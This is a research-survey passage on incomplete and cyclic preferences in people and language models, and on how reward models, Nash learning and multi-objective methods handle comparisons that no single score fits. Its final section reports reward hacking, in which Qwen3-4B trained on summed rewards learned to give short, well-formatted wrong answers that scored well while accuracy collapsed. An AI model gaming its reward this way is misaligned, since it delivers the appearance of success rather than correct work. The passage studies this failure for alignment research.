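### Answering "I don't know"

An experimenter can also ask people whether they can rank two options, but then has to decide what to pay those who say no. If a coin toss determines the payment, people who can rank the options but like coin tosses will also say no. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, avoided this problem by never paying participants for the comparisons themselves. Instead, an algorithm learned each participant's preferences from her answers and then picked a gamble for her in a choice she had not seen. In each comparison, she could prefer either gamble, rank them exactly the same, or say that she did not know how she ranked them. The algorithm ignored comparisons where she said she did not know.

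The gambles were simple. One paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, was a verb and $14 if it was not. Of 639 participants, 39% said at least once that they did not know, and they gave that answer in about three of every 50 comparisons. Across all participants, it was the answer in only 2% to 3% of comparisons. When the options were more complex and ambiguous, the share of participants who gave it rose to 76%.

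When the same participants were forced to choose in the same comparisons, their choices violated transitivity much more often. Nielsen and Rigotti attribute about a third of these violations to pairs that a participant could not rank or found equally good. They also report that 95% of participants reversed at least one strict preference between the two versions, which they count as indirect evidence of incompleteness.

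That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a person who reverses each preference by mistake with a probability of only 6% has about a 95% chance of at least one reversal in 50 comparisons (1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). Nielsen and Rigotti reply that people most often reversed their preferences on the pairs that others said they could not rank. Incompleteness predicts this pattern, but people also make more mistakes on difficult pairs.

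A participant might be unable to rank two gambles because she does not know how likely a verb is or because she does not know how much risk she wants to take. Among participants who were unsure of the chances, 43% reported gaps, compared with 36% of those who were sure. Telling participants the exact chances left the share reporting gaps about the same. Most of the gaps in this experiment therefore seem to come from tastes, which Dubra and colleagues represent with a set of utility functions.

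Halevy and colleagues object that participants might gain by misreporting, and that a participant who would like a coin toss best has no way to convey this to the algorithm. Nielsen and Rigotti admit that they can't rule out misreporting in theory, but they found little sign of it. Of the participants who used the answer, 75% said they did so because they didn't know which gamble they preferred.

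### Separating indecision from hedging

Halevy and colleagues designed a test that does not rely on self-reports. Their 218 participants bet on which of two shapes was larger. Everyone wants to bet on the larger shape, so any difficulty comes from beliefs, not tastes. Participants answered three questions in each round. In two of them, one for each shape, they stated what chance of winning the same prize in a lottery would be worth as much as a bet on that shape. They could give a single chance or a range, and a coin toss would decide between the bet and the lottery for any chance within the range. In the third, they could choose either bet or mix the two in any proportion.

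If she has complete preferences, her three answers must be consistent with each other. For example, an even mix of the left bet and a 50% lottery wins 75% of the time if the left shape is larger and 25% of the time if it is not. Betting on the left with a probability of 75% and on the right otherwise has the same odds, so she should treat the two alike. Halevy and colleagues worked out which answers are possible for people with complete preferences, including people who like to hedge. None of these people would give a range of 45% to 55% for both bets and then mix them evenly.

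Participants mixed the bets in 63% of rounds. Their answers fit indifference in 32% of these rounds and hedging in 38%. Neither explained the remaining 30%, which Halevy and colleagues attribute to incomplete preferences. They consider this share a minimum, because people with incomplete preferences can also give answers that fit complete preferences. Some of the 30% may be mistakes, but the share was still 26% among participants who passed three easy checks.

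One comparison suggests that having several features to weigh makes options harder to rank. Participants saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas. They picked the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. Half of the participants valued both bets at exactly 50% for the squares, which differ only in side length, but only 18% did so for the rectangles, which can differ in both height and width. The share of answers that no complete preferences in the broad class could explain rose from 19% for the squares to 28% for the rectangles.

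In these experiments, incomplete preferences are rare when people compare two simple sums of money and common when they face unknown odds or several features at once. No single experiment has ruled out every other explanation. But a taste for flexibility cannot explain the urn results, and a taste for randomising cannot explain all of the answers about shapes, while incomplete preferences can explain both.

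### Cycles in human choice

The best-known evidence of cycles comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). The first of his five gambles paid $5 with a chance of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but raised the chance of winning by 1/24, so the last paid $4 with a chance of 11/24. He drew the chances as slices of a disc, so those of neighbouring gambles looked almost the same. Some participants usually chose the larger prize when comparing neighbours but the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last, so their preferences formed a cycle.

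Tversky picked these eight participants from 18 because they had shown signs of the pattern in an earlier session, so his results suggest that cycles are possible but don't show how common they are. People also don't always make the same choice when given the same options, so Tversky looked at what each person chose most of the time. Those majority choices can form a cycle even if no one's preferences do.

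Suppose a person's ranking of A, B and C is always complete and transitive, but each time someone asks, it is equally likely to be A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. She then chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her majority choices form a cycle although no single ranking contains one, as happens in a majority vote among three voters who each hold one of these rankings.

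A stricter test can tell some real cycles from varying preferences. Let p(A, B) be how often she chooses A over B. Any transitive ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A. If her preferences are transitive but vary, then

1 ≤ p(A, B) + p(B, C) + p(C, A) ≤ 2.

In the example, the sum is exactly 2. If she made each of the three choices 80% of the time, the sum would be 2.4, and no mixture of transitive rankings could explain her choices.

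Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober applied this kind of test to Tversky's data and other studies of cycles in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), and found that most of the data fit transitive preferences that vary. This undermines the best-known evidence for cycles but does not prove that preferences are transitive. With three options, two thirds of all possible combinations of frequencies pass the test, although the test is more demanding with more options.

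The result does not support completeness either, because participants had to choose and the analysis assumed that each of the varying rankings was complete. The transplant service that tosses a coin for pairs it leaves unranked would also pass the test.

### One utility function for a language model

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, which makes frequencies easy to measure. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made models choose between pairs of described outcomes and tried to explain the choices with one utility function. They used a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome's score varies from one comparison to the next around an average. If A has average μ(A) and variance σ²(A), and B likewise, the probability of choosing A over B is

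Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

More capable models fit this description better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent utilities emerge as models grow. They also found that larger models choose more decisively, which they treat as a form of completeness.

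The evidence on cycles is relevant to transitivity, but when a model has to choose, its decisiveness is weak evidence that its preferences are complete. A model could use a fixed rule, such as taking the plan that saves more lives, to settle every pair that its preferences leave open. Its forced choices would then be perfectly decisive and transitive, even if it would have called some pairs incomparable given the option.

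People often use language models to judge other models' answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues showed these judgements can be non-transitive, and that the resulting rankings then depend on the baseline, the model against which the others compete. Suppose a judge's preferences form a cycle, in which it prefers A's answers to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's. If A is the baseline, C ranks above B because C beats A and B loses to A, even though the judge prefers B's answers when it compares B and C directly.

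### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues tested whether one noisy ranking can explain the choices of seven open models, which anyone can download. Each model did four tasks with 50 items each. In two tasks, which had correct answers, the models judged which of two American cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, they judged which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, a task taken from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each model compared every pair of items many times, with four wordings and in both orders.

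Their test uses a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. The rule must hold if each item has one score and the same kind of random noise affects every item. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, broke the rule badly. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

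Chawla and colleagues rejected a single noisy ranking as an explanation of the choices for nearly every combination of model and task. Choice frequencies still violated the requirements of such a ranking when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed, but the size of the violations varied widely. The average shortfall from the required frequency typically exceeded what chance would produce by about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

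Choices can break this rule without forming a cycle. The coin-tossing transplant service always chooses P+ over P and chooses P over Q half of the time. Under the rule, it should then always choose P+ over Q, but it does so only half of the time. This is the small improvement test applied to choice frequencies instead of preferences. Choices based on a single ranking can also break the rule if some items have noisier scores than others. Mazeika and colleagues' model allows noise to differ between items, so a violation of the rule does not directly refute the model.

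Chawla and colleagues propose that models switch between several transitive rankings. In their mixture model, a language model first draws one of up to five rankings. With probability α it then picks an item at random, and otherwise it chooses according to the two items' scores in that ranking. If the scores are a and b, it chooses the first item with probability

α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(b − a)).

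They summarise each result as an effective number of rankings. This number is 1 if a single ranking gets all the weight, 2 if two rankings share it equally, and between 1 and 2 if one of the two gets more. An asterisk marks estimates that are unreliable because the fit converged poorly.

| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
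| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The figure for people comes from three rankings of whom to spare, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The first mostly places children and pregnant women high and executives and criminals low. The second places high-status, law-abiding people high, such as doctors and executives. The third resembles neither. These rankings come from the pooled choices of many people, so they do not show that any one person switches between them. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking, which resembles the most common human one.

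To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on those pairs. In most cases, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations.

A model whose choices fit several rankings does not necessarily have several sets of values. Questions about city populations have correct answers, but it still took more than two rankings to describe the answers of four of the seven models. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion.

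The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. One ranking was enough for OLMo 3 7B's choices about half-lives, but those choices broke strong stochastic transitivity by about 8 percentage points more than chance would produce. The highest figures are close to the limit of five rankings, and in tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise affecting related items together could look like several rankings.

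The experiment provides even less evidence about incompleteness. The models sometimes refused to choose or said they were choosing at random, especially in moral dilemmas. The analysis dropped answers that named neither option and treated random picks as noise. Each ranking has a single α for all pairs, so the mixture model cannot represent a language model whose preferences are clear for most pairs but leave a few incomparable.

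### Questions that the data do not settle

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked models about someone else's preferences, so the right answer is known, even when it is that the data do not settle the question. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B, all released in 2025, so newer models may do better.

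In one task, a model received a person's ranking of 50 items and had to predict which of two bundles she would prefer. Suppose one bundle has her first and fourth choices and the other has her second and third. The first bundle has both the best and the worst of the four items, so the ranking of single items does not determine which bundle she prefers. For 0% to 20% of such pairs, depending on the model and the kind of ranking, the models answered that they could not tell. When one bundle was at least as good item by item, the models were almost always right.

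Nearly all the unsupported answers followed the same rule of preferring the bundle with the highest-ranked item. The models applied it even when one bundle held a single item and the other more than 20. They rarely labeled this an assumption. Describing the preferences as a person's taste in meals made almost no difference, and when the models could write and run code, they built the same assumption into their programs.

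Another task tested partial orders directly. A model saw a list of comparisons among 100 items and had to say whether one item was preferred to another. The answer follows if a chain of comparisons connects the two, and otherwise the pair is open. Hosseini and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice version with the option "not enough information to decide". With 150 comparisons on the list and chains of nine for the settled pairs, the models gave the right answer this often:

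| | Open pairs | Open pairs, with the option | Settled pairs | Settled pairs, with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

Without the option to call a pair open, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every open question as if the data settled it. It usually judged by the items' relative standing, for instance by counting how many others each one beat. This method is close to the counting score, which also ranks pairs that a partial order leaves open. With the option, Claude correctly called every open pair open, but it also called two thirds of the settled pairs open.

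GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B did well on open pairs partly because they stopped searching too early. On settled pairs, they often stopped before finding the chain that settled the question, and wrongly called the pair open. A high rate of "cannot tell" answers is therefore good evidence of understanding only if the model also answers the settled questions correctly. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on both kinds of pair, and only when it had the option to answer "cannot tell".

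These results concern how models read other people's preferences, not what the models themselves prefer. The open pairs also lack data and are not necessarily incomparable, since the person may well have a preference between the two bundles that her ranking of single items does not reveal. But the same habit may affect models that make moral choices. Hosseini and colleagues cite *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), a study of kidney allocation in which models did not reproduce the indecision that people express about hard cases.

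## Training AI systems on comparisons that no single score fits

Developers who train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers first fit a reward model, which gives every answer a number, and then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. If people's preferences have gaps or cycles, no reward model can reproduce them, and the fitted model replaces them with a single ranking of all the answers.

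### The Bradley-Terry formula

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person picks A is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The predicted probability that someone chooses one option over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first option's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Each observed choice adds a loss of log(1 + e^(r(loser) − r(winner))), and fitting the model means finding the rewards with the smallest total loss.

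Suppose the transplant service ranks its five plans by dominance and tosses a coin to choose between incomparable ones. If every pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.42 for P+ and Q, 0 for R, and −0.42 for P and D.

| Choice | How often the service makes it | What the fitted formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| P+ over P | 100% | 70% |
| P+ over D | 50% | 70% |
| P+ over R | 50% | 60% |
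| P+ over Q | 50% | 50% |

The formula makes the same prediction for P+ versus P, where there is a firm preference for P+, as for P+ versus D, a pair the service cannot rank.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit with no restrictions on the rewards ranks options by their Borda score, here the share of all comparisons that each option wins. If the service prefers one plan to another, the preferred plan does at least as well against every third plan, so it wins a larger share. The fitted rewards are therefore a strict monotone, and maximising them leads to a maximal plan, but never to R, which is also maximal.

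### Majority cycles

Reward models usually combine the choices of many people, and majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person's ranking is transitive. For example, if three raters rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split two to one.

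In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that an answer which most raters prefer to another have the higher reward. They prove that, if there are no ties, such a reward exists exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. In a cycle, each answer would need a higher reward than the next, and the last a higher reward than the first, which is impossible whatever formula is used. Without a cycle, the majority's preferences are complete and transitive, so the number of other answers each one beats can serve as its reward.

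Checking for cycles of three is enough. Comparing the first and third answers in a longer cycle always reveals a shorter one. If the third wins, the first three answers form a cycle. If the first wins, removing the second leaves a cycle one answer shorter. Repeating this step always ends with a cycle of three.

With three answers, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of all ways of dividing raters among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. For n answers and at least three raters who each draw a ranking at random, they prove that the probability of at least one cycle is no lower than

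1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It therefore approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

If three raters each rank three answers at random, their majority preferences form a cycle with probability 1/18. A set of 300 answers can be divided into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

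Real raters mostly agree that a helpful answer is better than gibberish, so their rankings are not random. Liu and colleagues call the assumption of uniformly random rankings unrealistic and extend the result to rankings that favour some answers, provided the weights behind them stay within fixed limits. The constants depend on those limits and on the number of raters, so cycles may become likely only among a very large number of answers. A single cycle among hundreds of answers is also a small defect. The theorem shows that a perfect reward model is unlikely to exist, but it does not measure how many comparisons the best one gets wrong.

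### Nash learning from human feedback

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method that does without rewards in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They train a preference model that takes two answers and estimates how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. Two copies of the language model then play a game in which each tries to give the answer that people prefer. If P(π beats π′) is the probability that people prefer an answer from policy π to one from policy π′, the aim is to find

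max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

A solution wins at least half the time against any opponent. In practice, a penalty also keeps the copies close to the model they started from.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Each answer loses to one of the others, so only a random mixture of the three can win half the time against each of them.

1. Against A, B is 20 percentage points behind and C is 20 points ahead. To break even, B and C must be equally likely.
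2. Against B, A is 20 points ahead and C is 40 points behind. To break even, A must be twice as likely as C.
3. The mixture therefore gives A half of the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. It also breaks even against C, where A is 20 points behind and B is 40 points ahead.

An unrestricted reward model fitted to the same raters would rank B first, because B wins 55% of its comparisons on average, against 50% for A and 45% for C. A language model trained to maximise that reward would always answer B, although 60% of raters prefer A to B.

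Whichever answer the mixture produces, at least 60% of raters would have preferred a particular other one. The mixture wins as many comparisons as it loses only on average over many draws. Two people who ask the same question may also get different answers purely by chance. That hardly matters for a joke, but it would be difficult to defend in advice about who should receive a kidney.

Liu and colleagues see the randomness as an advantage, because it keeps a model from always giving the same answer and ignoring everyone who prefers another. They prove that, without ties, the game has a solution that always gives one answer if and only if a majority prefers that answer to each of the others. The solution can still be a single answer when some of the answers form a cycle. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle, but majorities of 53%, 52% and 51% prefer a fourth answer to each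 of them, so Nash learning always gives the fourth. Such a winner is unlikely when there are many answers. For three raters with random rankings of n answers, the chance that one exists is roughly proportional to 1/√n.

Kim and colleagues point out that when raters split almost evenly between two answers, both Nash learning and an ordinary reward model always give the one that slightly more than half prefer. They would instead base an answer's probability on the share of people who like it best, but comparisons of pairs are not enough to determine that share. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it also would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. Their method therefore works out every population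 that fits the comparisons and chooses probabilities that guarantee each group some representation.

Nash learning suits incomparable options better than the Bradley-Terry formula does. If the transplant service tosses a coin for incomparable pairs, any lottery over P+, Q and R wins at least half the time against every plan, because no plan is preferred to any of the three. A lottery that sometimes gives P loses on average to P+, and one that sometimes gives D loses on average to Q. The solutions are therefore exactly the lotteries over maximal plans, and the same argument works for any finite partial order. But the argument relies on the coin tosses. If the service always decided incomparable pairs by the number of lives saved, the preference model would learn a preference for P over Q that the service does not have.

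### How a fit can reverse a unanimous preference

In practice, a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it computes the reward from an answer's features. This restriction can make it score one answer above another that every rater prefers.

For example, suppose four answers have marks out of 100 for helpfulness and harmlessness. Two raters care only about helpfulness and one cares only about harmlessness. All three compare every pair of answers, and the reward has to be a weighted sum of the two marks. The last column gives the rewards that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, with answer A's reward set to zero.

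| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 13 | 93 | −0.013 |
| A | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 0.41 |
| C | 90 | 10 | 0.87 |

All three raters prefer A+ to A because it is both more helpful and more harmless. But the best fit gives helpfulness a weight of 0.0033 and harmlessness a weight of −0.0076, so A gets a higher reward than A+. Two of the three raters prefer B to A. B is only slightly more helpful than A but far less harmless, so the easiest way to score B well above A is to give harmlessness a negative weight.

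A+ and A are so alike that their rewards are nearly equal under any moderate weights, so ranking them in the wrong order raises the loss on that pair only from 0.693, its value for a tie, to 0.700. Larger weights would spread all the rewards further apart. But the raters disagree about every other pair, so a wide gap on any of those pairs would greatly raise the loss whenever a rater chose the option with the lower reward.

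Ge, Halpern and colleagues discovered this problem in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They prove that every rule that fits a linear reward by minimising a loss in a broad class of convex functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss, can reverse unanimous preferences. Such rules can also fail to return the majority's ranking, even when the majority's preferences contain no cycles and a linear reward could reproduce that ranking. A rule that uses only the majority's verdict on each pair can still reverse unanimous preferences.

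Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, describe the limit on the weights as a budget and note that comparisons between very different answers have the most influence on how it is divided. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, as developers do when they have answers judged against a written list. Unanimity then means that one answer is better on every principle. This makes the failure more serious, because a large group of human raters will rarely all prefer the same answer, whereas two or three principles often favor the same one.

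Unanimity can still fail with richer reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer, any fixed width and a limit on their parameters. However, their counterexamples need more answers as the model becomes more flexible, so a richer model can fix any particular one. They also prove that linear rewards satisfy unanimity under suitable conditions if the comparisons point equally in all directions in the space of features and all have the same length. Developers could move towards this by choosing which pairs to show people, though the rewards can still fail to match the majority's ranking.

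Ge and colleagues' remedy uses a voting rule to build a ranking from the top down, allowing only rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It works only if such a ranking exists. For example, if three answers have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, no linear reward can put the middle one first, even if everyone prefers it. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, do not assume that such a ranking exists. They let each answer's reward depart from the linear formula and find the smallest total departure needed to respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as their method can keep. Where majority preferences form cycles, they drop enough of them to break the cycles, but never a unanimous one. They also correct a wrong value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but the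 theorem still holds.

These corrections apply only to answers in the data, so a new answer gets its reward from the linear formula alone. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also penalise the formula for each comparison it gets wrong. On a set of real judgements, the resulting linear reward violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley-Terry fit. The total departure measures how badly the preferences fit the features, but the remaining violations show that there may be no linear formula that is good enough.

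A weighted sum with a negative weight can reverse a shared preference, so the negative weight on harmlessness reveals the mistake immediately in the example with four answers. The mistake would be harder to find in a real reward model, because the features are thousands of learned numbers that nobody has labelled as helpfulness or harmlessness.

### How a forced choice looks to the learner

Someone who must choose between options she can't compare may choose at random, picking one today and the other tomorrow, which can also make her seem irrational. Benavoli and colleagues prove this for a machine that learns a person's utility from her choices. If the machine assumes that her preferences are complete, it has to treat at least one of these choices as a mistake.

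If someone asks the transplant service to compare P+, P and Q in pairs, its coin flips will rank P over Q and Q over P+ a quarter of the time. Because the service firmly prefers P+ to P, these answers form a cycle. If someone asks about all ten pairs of plans twice, the service will reverse four of its answers on average, and the chance that it repeats all ten is 1 in 256. Yet every choice is permissible under its preferences, and thinking harder would not make its answers more stable.

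In Benavoli and colleagues' model, wrongly judging a person irrational matters because a machine has less reason to leave decisions to someone whose judgement it rates as unreliable. They conclude that the learner must allow for incomplete preferences. If it treated the variation as noise instead, that noise would also lower its confidence in the firm preference for P+ over P.

### Adding "incomparable" as an answer

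When raters decline to choose, developers often discard the comparison. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats such comparisons as information about a conflict between objectives. A person compares two courses of action and gives one of the four possible verdicts, including "incomparable". The learner then estimates one utility for each of d objectives. The method requires d in advance, because finding the smallest sufficient number of objectives is as hard as finding the dimension of a partial order.

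Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry formula starts from the differences between the two options on the d objectives. Let s be the sum of these differences and v their standard deviation. Each label gets a score:

- First better: s/2
- Second better: −s/2
- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: γ√d · v + β

The probability of a label is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four labels' scores. The constants α and β set how readily the person calls options equal or incomparable, and γ sets how sensitive she is to conflict. With one objective and only the first two labels allowed, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula.

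Take plans P and Q, and use their marks as utilities. P saves 6 more lives and scores 4 lower on fairness, so the differences are 6 and −4. Their sum is 2 and their standard deviation is 5. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Label | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| P is better | 1 | 6.8% |
| Q is better | −1 | 0.9% |
| Equally good | 1 | 6.8% |
| Incomparable | 3.54 | 85.5% |

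The formula handles slight improvements less well, and the small improvement test depends on detecting them. For P+ and P, with differences of 0 and 1, it gives "equally good" the highest probability, 42%, and "P+ is better" only 26%.

γ is also hard to choose. If it is too high, the formula classifies a large gain on one objective as incomparable even when no objective gets worse. If it is too low and there are three or more objectives, the formula can miss real conflicts. Drago and colleagues show that with four or more objectives, no value of γ avoids both errors.

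### Why the loss cannot be convex

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference between two rewards, so a method that always moves downhill cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Adding the fourth label makes the loss non-convex.

The loss for the label "incomparable" is not convex. With the constants above, it is 0.13 both when the differences are 5 and −5 and when they are −5 and 5, but it is 1.74 at the midpoint, where both differences are zero. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

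Drago and colleagues prove that every reasonable formula has this problem. They call a formula reasonable if its most likely label is "equally good" when all differences are zero, "incomparable" when the objectives conflict strongly, and a preference when one option is far ahead on everything. One can see why by following a line of pairs from an extreme conflict in one direction, through an exact tie, to an extreme conflict in the other.

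1. Suppose the loss is convex for every label. At both ends "incomparable" is the likeliest of four labels, so its probability is above 1/4 and its loss stays bounded. A convex function that stays bounded along a whole line is constant. The probability of "incomparable" is therefore the same number c at every point, even at the tie.
2. At the tie "equally good" is likelier than that, so its probability is above c. Towards both ends it falls below c. If it stayed above zero at both ends, its loss would also be bounded and constant, so it must shrink to zero at one end. Call that end the right.
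3. At the right end the two preference labels share the remaining 1 − c, and each has less than c. If one of them also shrank to zero, c would have to be above 1/2, but then "equally good" could not have been above c at the tie. So both keep a positive probability there.
4. A convex loss that stays bounded towards the right never rises in that direction, so neither preference label becomes less likely as one moves right. "Equally good" therefore never becomes more likely. At the left end it must be at least as likely as at the tie, which is above c. But "incomparable" is supposed to be the likeliest label there, which is a contradiction.

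An "incomparable" label means that the objectives conflict, but it doesn't indicate which option is better on which objective, so training may settle on a wrong explanation of the conflict. Drago and colleagues' bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable pairs and does not shrink with more data. They give a procedure for two objectives that finds the best fit whenever one exists, but the problem remains open for three.

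### What the four labels leave unknown

Even a perfect fit does not reveal every objective, because the formula uses only the sum and the spread of the differences. Any two sets of objectives that give the same sum and spread for every pair produce the same labels.

With two objectives, the labels determine the utilities up to swapping the objectives and one unknown scale. The labels fit large conflicts and high sensitivity to small conflicts equally well, because halving the conflict and doubling γ leaves every prediction unchanged. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities fit equally well. For example, utility differences of 3, 0 and 0 between two options have the same sum and spread as differences of −1, 2 and 2. The formula therefore gives every label the same probability in both cases, even though one option dominates the other in the first case and the two are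 incomparable in the second.

The labels always determine the sum of the objectives, so a learner can find the policies that are best when all objectives count equally. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighted sum of the learned utilities is also best for some weighted sum of the true ones. With three, such policies may be only approximately Pareto optimal if their weights are far from equal, and with more than three, the results offer little assurance about such policies. The evidence is mostly mathematical, with one small simulated example. Nobody has yet shown that people use the four labels as the formula assumes.

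### Adding several valid rewards

Developers can avoid guessing the objectives by writing a separate reward for each one, such as correctness, format and length. They usually add these rewards up with fixed weights. If the weights are positive, no other result dominates the one that maximises the sum. But experiments in 2026 found that training on such sums can ruin performance on the most important reward.

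In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The model could earn up to one point each for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Their main training method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three points.

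Yuan and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts the weights during training. It raises the weight of any reward that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, the scores out of 100 were:

| | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

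The fixed weights did better on the equally weighted score used in training, with an average of 75.4 against 66.8. Neither result dominates the other, so the two are incomparable by that test. The fixed weights failed only if accuracy matters more than the other two rewards, a priority that the equal weighting did not include.

Giving accuracy twice the weight of each other reward raised it only to 45.9, still below its level before training. With equal weights, an older training method called PPO ended at an accuracy of 54.3, so the damage came partly from adding the rewards together and partly from how GRPO optimised the sum. In a second model, accuracy started at only 8.5 and rose to 15.9 with equal weights. When the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which mostly rise together, fixed and adaptive weights gave almost the same results.

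Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain why training on several rewards tends to favour an easy one. Suppose a model can answer in two ways. The first always earns the point for brevity and never the point for correctness, while the second earns the point for correctness 90% of the time and never the point for brevity. The unweighted sum averages 1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so maximising it favours short wrong answers. They prove that in a simple model of this kind, GRPO moves towards the easier reward from any starting point, even if some answers can earn both points.

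Putting a small weight on the easy reward may not help, because GRPO divides each answer's lead over the group's average by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and only one is short. The short answer gets 0.5 if brevity has a weight of 0.5, or 0.1 if the weight is 0.1, and the others get 0. After the division, the short answer's lead is about 2.65 in both cases, so lowering the weight has no effect.

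Li and colleagues tested several pairs of rewards. One reward in each pair was for correctness, and the other was for answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), negative final answers, or programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. The reward for negative answers was deliberately bad, but developers do want short answers and fast programs. The table gives the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of four attempts.

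| Training reward | With brevity | With negative answers | With speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 7.6% | 45.9% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 63.4% | 59.3% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 4.1% | 35.0% |
| Gated | 58.1% | 63.2% | 59.5% |

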